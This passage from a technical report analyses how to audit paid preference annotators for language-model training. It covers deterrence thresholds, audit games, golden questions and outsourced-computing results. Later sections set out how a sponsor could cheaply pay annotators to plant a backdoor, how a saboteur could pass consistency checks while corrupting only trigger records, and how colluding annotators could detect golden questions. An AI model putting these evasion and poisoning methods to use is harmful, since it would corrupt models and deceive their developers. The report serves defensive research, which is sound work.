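Recent work on preference data mostly does not address whether the attacker knows which check is used. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) looks for the smallest number of false comparisons that would teach a model a chosen behaviour, and includes no auditor in the problem. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that work on unreliable preference data typically assumes random errors rather than an attacker who chooses which comparisons to corrupt. The DPO experiments described earlier measured what an attacker gains by knowing the dataset and the model, but not what it would gain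 by also knowing the check.

The image results may not carry over to preference data either. A photograph of a truck has one correct label, which similar photographs can confirm. A preference mark records which of two answers an annotator judged better, so the prototype test would have only two classes, "first answer" and "second answer", and neither has a typical member. The neighbourhood test could compare marks on similar prompts and answers, but honest annotators disagree on those as well.

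## An annotator who cheats only when it pays

The attackers so far have had to corrupt something in every round. A paid annotator can also do honest work, and many who cheat do not care about the model and only want to finish sooner and keep their job. The auditor can hope to do more than cap the harm from these annotators, because some audit rate may make honest work the better choice for them.

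### The deterrence threshold

Suppose an annotator gains g by cheating on a record, for example by marking an answer at random instead of reading both. The auditor checks the record with probability p, a check detects cheating with probability d, and detection costs the annotator L in lost pay and future work. Cheating then has an expected cost of p × d × L, so honesty pays when

p ≥ g / (dL).

With g = 0.40 dollars and L = 8 dollars, the threshold is 5% if checks are perfect and 10% if each check catches cheating half the time. At the threshold the annotator is indifferent, so the auditor should check slightly more often.

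The formula assumes that the annotator keeps the gain even if caught, since nobody can take back saved time. If detection also cancels the gain, the threshold is g / (d(L + g)), or 4.8% instead of 5%.

The timing of the checks matters more. Suppose the penalty is the loss of an account, which an annotator can lose only once. If the auditor checks 5% of records as they arrive and never misses a bad record it checks, someone who cheats on every record lasts 20 records on average, gaining 8 dollars and then losing 8. The threshold is therefore the same as for a single record. But if the auditor checks only at the end of the week, after 50 records, the annotator has gained 20 dollars and still cannot lose more than 8, so no audit rate deters the cheating. The auditor has to check sooner or make the penalty grow with the number of bad records.

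### Choosing the penalty

The formula suggests that an auditor could check less often by raising the penalty. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) studies an auditor who chooses both the checks and the penalty. Its main example is a hospital that checks whether employees have looked at patients' records without good reason. The model is a security game with one audit per round, in which the auditor also sets a penalty x. The attacker incurs the penalty only if an audit catches the attack, but the auditor loses a × x whatever happens. This loss represents the harm to productivity when employees work in fear. On an annotation platform, it could represent the loss of honest people who don't want to risk a large fine.

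In the three-batch example (gains of 10, 6 and 3, with detection cancelling the gain), no penalty could protect batch 3 under the minimax policy. But an auditor who sets the penalty and the audit probabilities together can protect all three batches. With a penalty of 12, an annotator expects no gain from cheating on a batch with gain g if its audit probability is at least g/(g + 12). The three batches therefore need audit probabilities of 0.455, 0.333 and 0.2, which add up to 0.988, just under the one available audit. If each unit of penalty costs the auditor 0.1, deterrence costs 1.2 per round and removes an expected harm of 3.75. If each unit costs more than about 0.31, the auditor would do better to accept the harm.

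Finding the best combination of audit probability and penalty is harder than solving an ordinary security game, because the attacker's payoff contains the product of these two unknowns. For a fixed penalty, the problem is a linear program. But the auditor's payoff can rise and fall several times as the penalty grows, so the auditor cannot find the best penalty by repeatedly halving the range. Trying closely spaced penalties can also take too long, because the spacing must be extremely fine when penalties sharply reduce the auditor's payoff.

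Blocki and colleagues first fix the batch that the attacker will prefer. They then prove that, at the optimum, every other batch is either never audited or exactly as attractive as the preferred one, apart from two boundary cases that are easy to solve. Sorting the batches by their value to the attacker leaves only about n ways to divide them into these two groups. For each division, the problem has a single unknown, and calculus reduces it to finding the roots of a polynomial. The algorithm repeats this for each possible preferred batch and keeps the best result.

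For one preferred batch, the method gets within ε of the best payoff in time of order n⁵K + n⁴ log(1/ε), where K is the number of bits used to write each input. The running time therefore grows slowly as ε shrinks. The model can include an option not to attack, which an honest annotator would take. It still needs the attacker's payoffs as inputs, but the time an annotator saves by guessing is easier for an auditor to estimate than the value of a backdoor to a competitor.

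### Many annotators and the worst equilibrium

An auditor usually deals with many annotators at once. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, by Das, Yu and Zhang, gives guarantees for this case. Each agent has a private type and may report a false one. The auditor pays according to the reported type, audits each kind of report with a fixed probability, and collects a penalty from anyone caught lying. Agents know the policy and play an equilibrium, where no agent could do better by changing only their own report. If several equilibria exist, the guarantee assumes the agents settle on the one that is worst for the auditor.

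The paper's example has two equally common types, which this report calls general annotators and specialists. The auditor pays 1 for general work, which is worth 3 to it, and 2 for specialist work, which is worth 4. A general annotator who poses as a specialist produces nothing of value. The penalty is 3 for falsely claiming to be a general annotator and 4 for falsely claiming to be a specialist. An audit costs 1.

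No annotator gains by claiming the lower pay, so the auditor checks only specialist claims, with probability p. A general annotator earns 1 by telling the truth and expects 2 − 4p from lying, so lying earns more when p is below 1/4. This matches the deterrence threshold, since the gain is 1, the penalty is 4 and checks are perfect. The auditor's average payoff per annotator is (4 − p)/2 if everyone is honest and p if everyone claims to be a specialist.

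| Audit rate for specialist claims | Worst behaviour in equilibrium | Auditor's payoff per annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | All claim to be specialists | 0.24 |
| Exactly 0.25 | All claim to be specialists | 0.25 |
| 0.26 | All are honest | 1.87 |
| 0.50 | All are honest | 1.75 |

As the audit rate falls towards 0.25, the payoff rises towards 1.875. At exactly 0.25, general annotators are indifferent, so in the worst equilibrium they all lie and the payoff drops to 0.25. No audit rate is optimal, because for any rate above 0.25, a rate slightly closer to 0.25 gives a higher payoff.

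An auditor can still get as close to the best payoff as it likes. Das, Yu and Zhang prove that, with any number of types, behaviour follows a threshold u, the most that anyone can expect from a lie. Types whose honest pay is above u tell the truth, and those whose honest pay is below u all choose from the same set of most profitable lies. The algorithm therefore only has to consider which type is the lowest to stay honest and which false claim everyone below it makes. For each pair, it tests two audit policies, one near each end of the range of u that produces this behaviour. With m types, the search covers on the order of m² policies and takes time of order m². With n agents, the resulting payoff is within 2nε of the best achievable, for any small enough ε.

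The best policy does not always deter everyone. In simulations with three types, when nearly all agents already had the highest type, the auditor did better by letting the rest claim it too than by running enough audits to stop them. Raising the penalty never hurts the auditor in this model, because the auditor can audit less and keep the same incentives. In the two-type example, doubling the penalty for a false specialist claim to 8 halves the threshold to 1/8. Unlike the model of Blocki and colleagues, this one does not charge the auditor for harsher penalties.

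The auditor may not know how common each type is, and the mix may change every round. For this case, Das, Yu and Zhang give a learning algorithm whose regret over T rounds grows at most as n√(T m² log m). It chooses among the same short list of policies and shrinks the margins as it goes, so average regret still falls toward zero even though there is no exact optimum. If the unstated constant were 1, the average regret per annotator would fall to 0.1 after about 280 rounds with two types and about 23,000 rounds with ten.

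An auditor might also wait for the reports before deciding how much to audit. Waiting brings no advantage if penalties rise proportionally no faster than pay. This condition holds in the example, where specialist pay is twice general pay but the penalty is only a third higher. Under any rule, agents end up facing some list of audit probabilities, which a fixed policy could also use. An adaptive rule can therefore help only by steering agents towards a better equilibrium, for example by threatening to audit everyone if too many claim to be specialists. Under the condition on penalties, a fixed policy can get arbitrarily close to the same payoff without the threat.

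That result assumes a cost per audit and no limit on the number of audits. When the number is fixed, each additional liar makes every lie less likely to be caught. Suppose 50 of 100 annotators are specialists and the auditor can make 13 checks. If everyone is honest, the checks cover 26% of specialist claims, which is enough to deter a single liar. If all 100 claim to be specialists, coverage falls to 13%, which is too low to deter lying. Universal honesty and universal lying are therefore both equilibria. The paper proves that, in this example, universal lying remains an equilibrium under every policy with at most 25 audits, and it gives an algorithm for finding an optimal adaptive policy when more are available.

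All of these theorems assume that the population is so large that no single report changes the totals, and that an audit always reveals a lie. Das, Yu and Zhang leave finite populations and unreliable audits to future work, but audits of preference data are usually unreliable.

### Paying and testing preference annotators

Even a conscientious annotator will sometimes disagree with an expert. If honest work fails a check with probability f, honesty carries an expected penalty too, and only the difference between d and f deters cheating. The threshold becomes

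p ≥ g / ((d − f)L).

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a careless annotator as someone who sometimes tosses a coin instead of reading. A coin toss agrees with any expert half the time, so d is 50% for someone who always guesses. The next table applies the threshold to this annotator with g = 0.40 dollars and L = 8 dollars. The failure rates of honest annotators are invented for illustration.

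| Kind of check | Honest work fails | Required audit rate | Honest annotator's expected loss per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review, fairly clear preferences | 20% | 17% | 0.27 dollars |
| Expert review, close calls | 45% | 100% | 3.60 dollars |
| Same record shown twice | 5% | 11% | 0.04 dollars |
| Question with a known answer | 2% | 10% | 0.02 dollars |

For close calls, the auditor would have to check everything, and honest annotators would pay most of the fines. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that real data is often close to this case. They calculated how many records an expert would have to inspect to tell a careful annotator from a somewhat careless one, even if the expert knew exactly what share of people would prefer each answer. On three of four preference datasets, the expert needed between 100 and 500 records per annotator to keep errors reasonably low. For someone who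 marks 1,000 records a week, that could mean rechecking several hundred each week. They remark that a company able to pay for this could hire the experts as annotators instead.

They propose repeating some records and checking whether the annotator makes the same choice both times. This needs no expert and works even when people legitimately disagree, provided each person is consistent. In their calculations on real preference data, the method usually separated careful from careless annotators with fewer checks than expert review, especially where most choices were close. However, an annotator who always picks the longer answer would also be consistent, without reading either one.

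Questions with known answers, called golden questions, avoid that weakness. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, say that these questions should have nearly certain answers and look like ordinary work. They select the comparisons for which a reward model has the highest confidence. On most of six preference datasets, the model's preference matched the human label for over 90% of the top tenth of records by confidence. Human experts can then remove any doubtful ones. They recommend using a few tens to a hundred golden questions, because annotators can exploit a system that has too few.

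They tested the method with 90 annotators on Prolific, a platform for recruiting paid study participants. Some test questions were golden questions selected in this way, and others contained an explicit instruction, such as to select the first option. Annotators who answered all the golden questions correctly were also more accurate on the remaining work. The gap was larger than the one for explicit instructions, which careless annotators can spot. This is evidence that golden questions sort annotators better. The result doesn't show how much harder people work when they know golden questions are present, which is what deterrence depends on.

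Fining people for a single mistake would be harsh, so both papers analyse pay based on the results of n checks. They measure how much less the company gets than it would if it could observe effort directly. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that this shortfall shrinks as 1/√(n log n) if annotators receive a bonus for passing a test. If pay rises linearly with the share of checks passed, the shortfall shrinks as 1/n, the fastest rate of any contract. Going from 100 to 1,000 checks therefore divides the shortfall by ten under linear pay but only by about four under the bonus. Liu, Cai and colleagues extend the result for bonuses to a broad class of tests.

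The bonus does badly because annotators adjust their effort in response to it. With more checks, an annotator can safely work closer to the pass mark, so the company gains less from the extra precision than ordinary statistics would suggest. Earlier work shows that if annotators could choose from only a few levels of effort, the shortfall under a bonus would shrink exponentially. The slower rate is more realistic because a real annotator can always read a little less carefully.

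### Two results from outsourced computing

The following two results give related guarantees for companies that pay strangers to run computations. Both assume an attacker who cares about pay, though neither concerns annotators.

Akbari Nodehi, Moradi and colleagues (2026), in *Game of Coding for Vector-Valued Computations*, study an adversary that wants to distort a result but gains only if the collector accepts its report. Two workers, one of them the adversary, compute the same quantity, and the honest worker's error is at most Δ. The collector announces in advance that it will accept the two reports and use their average only if they differ by at most η × Δ. A stricter limit keeps errors smaller but rejects more results.

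When the report is a single number and η = 2, an adversary that shifts its report by Δ is always accepted and moves the average by 0.5Δ. If it shifts by 2Δ, the collector accepts only half the time, but the average error in accepted results is 1.25Δ. The adversary's choice depends on how much it values acceptance relative to damage. A collector that knows these preferences can predict the choice and set η accordingly. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues prove that a search over two numbers is enough to find the equilibrium, although the adversary can choose from infinitely many error distributions.

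People who poison preference data also need their records to be accepted, because a discarded record does not affect the model. But a preference mark is a choice between two answers, so an auditor cannot reject marks for being slightly too far apart. The auditor would have to compare rates of agreement over many records, which the theorem does not cover.

In *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) study a worker who can cheat repeatedly. The worker is a provider that promises to answer queries with a particular language model but can save money by secretly using a cheaper one. It posts a deposit and loses a share of it whenever an audit catches the substitution. For a single round, the condition for honesty is the same as the deterrence threshold with perfect checks.

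Over many rounds, this condition can fail. Suppose the deposit is 40 dollars, each detected cheat costs a fifth of what remains, cheating gains 0.40 dollars and the audit rate is 5%. The first penalty is 8 dollars, just enough to deter. After one detection, the deposit is down to 32 dollars and the next penalty is only 6.40, so cheating has an expected cost of 0.32 dollars and pays from then on. Shang and colleagues prove that the initial penalty must be larger by a factor of at least

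1 + δcα / (1 − δ),

where c is the audit rate, α is the share of the deposit lost and δ is the weight the provider puts on the next round. In the example, the deposit would have to be at least 47.60 dollars if δ is 0.95 and 79.60 if it is 0.99. Taking the whole deposit at once would solve the problem, but then a single false alarm could ruin an honest provider.

Their alternative raises the audit rate when a provider looks suspicious. A suspicion score combines signals such as unusual outputs or response times, and the audit rate is a baseline plus β times the score. Penalties also rise with suspicion, and the deposit stays at risk for a while after the provider asks to leave. With δ = 0.95, increasing β from 0 to 0.5 lowers the required baseline audit rate from 0.370 to 0.145. At β = 1, almost no baseline audits are needed.

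These figures come from a test case with a deposit of only 0.3 times the provider's pay per round. With a deposit of about 120 times that pay, which is closer to real services, the penalties deter cheating so strongly that suspicion no longer affects the required baseline. The theorem covers only providers that cheat at a constant rate above a chosen minimum. In simulations with penalties like those of an existing service, the best constant-rate cheater still earned about 3% more than an honest provider, and this gain disappeared only after the basic penalty rose by half.

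The saving also requires an honest provider's suspicion score to fall to zero. An honest annotator with unusual opinions might look suspicious every week. The auditor would then use its extra checks on that person, while a careful saboteur with ordinary opinions would attract none.

### Whom the threshold does not deter

A saboteur who doesn't care about pay can lose only access, so no audit rate makes honesty more attractive. Against this attacker, the auditor has to rely on the caps on expected harm, which don't depend on what the attacker wants.

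A sponsor can also pay annotators for the risk. With an audit rate of 10% and checks that catch half of all cheating, each corrupted record costs an annotator $0.40 in expected penalties. If 250 records are enough for a backdoor, as in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, the sponsor can cover the expected penalties for the whole attack with $100. The audit rate that stops people from guessing to save time therefore barely deters a company that wants to influence a model. The sponsor may need to pay even less, because deliberate corruption is often harder to detect than guessing. A saboteur can answer every golden question correctly and repeated records consistently, and corrupt only the records that contain the trigger.

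Replaceable accounts raise the threshold even for people who do care about money. If a banned annotator can open a new account for 1 dollar and loses nothing else, L is 1 dollar instead of 8. The required audit rate rises to 40% with perfect checks and 80% with checks that catch half. If a new account costs less than 0.40 dollars, even perfect checks of everything won't deter cheating. The auditor can restore the penalty by delaying payment a few weeks and withholding it from anyone it catches, though this makes the work less attractive to honest people.

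Shang and colleagues try to stop providers from returning under new identities by treating newcomers with some suspicion. They state in a lemma that this initial suspicion must be above a certain level, but their proof gives the opposite inequality, so the result is unreliable as printed. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues cite an earlier proof that fake identities do not undermine the game of coding, but that proof concerns reports of single numbers.

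Collusion matters when one annotator's risk depends on what others do. If a trusted reviewer checks every record with the same fixed probability, coordinating doesn't change anyone's chance of getting caught. If the auditor instead looks for disagreements between annotators, two colluders who mark the same record the same way will pass. A group can also uncover golden questions by comparing assignments. Suppose the auditor draws ten golden questions for each annotator from a pool of 100 and gives every ordinary question to only one person, so that any repeated question must be golden. In a group of 20, each member can expect to identify about 86% of their golden questions this way. If they guess on everything else, the detection rate for guessing falls from 50% to about 7%, and the required share of golden questions rises from 10% to 74%. Giving ordinary questions to several people as well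 would hide the golden ones, but the auditor would have to pay for the extra answers.

Finally, deterrence can work against the purpose of collecting preferences when the right label is open to dispute. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on building a large preference dataset, reports that even trained annotators often could not say with confidence which answer was better. Some developers want to know what annotators themselves think. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that it largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what is helpful or harmful. An annotator who loses money for disagreeing with a reviewer has a reason to guess the reviewer's opinion instead of giving their own. If the penalty is high enough, the auditor may get very consistent data that mostly records what annotators believe the reviewer wants.
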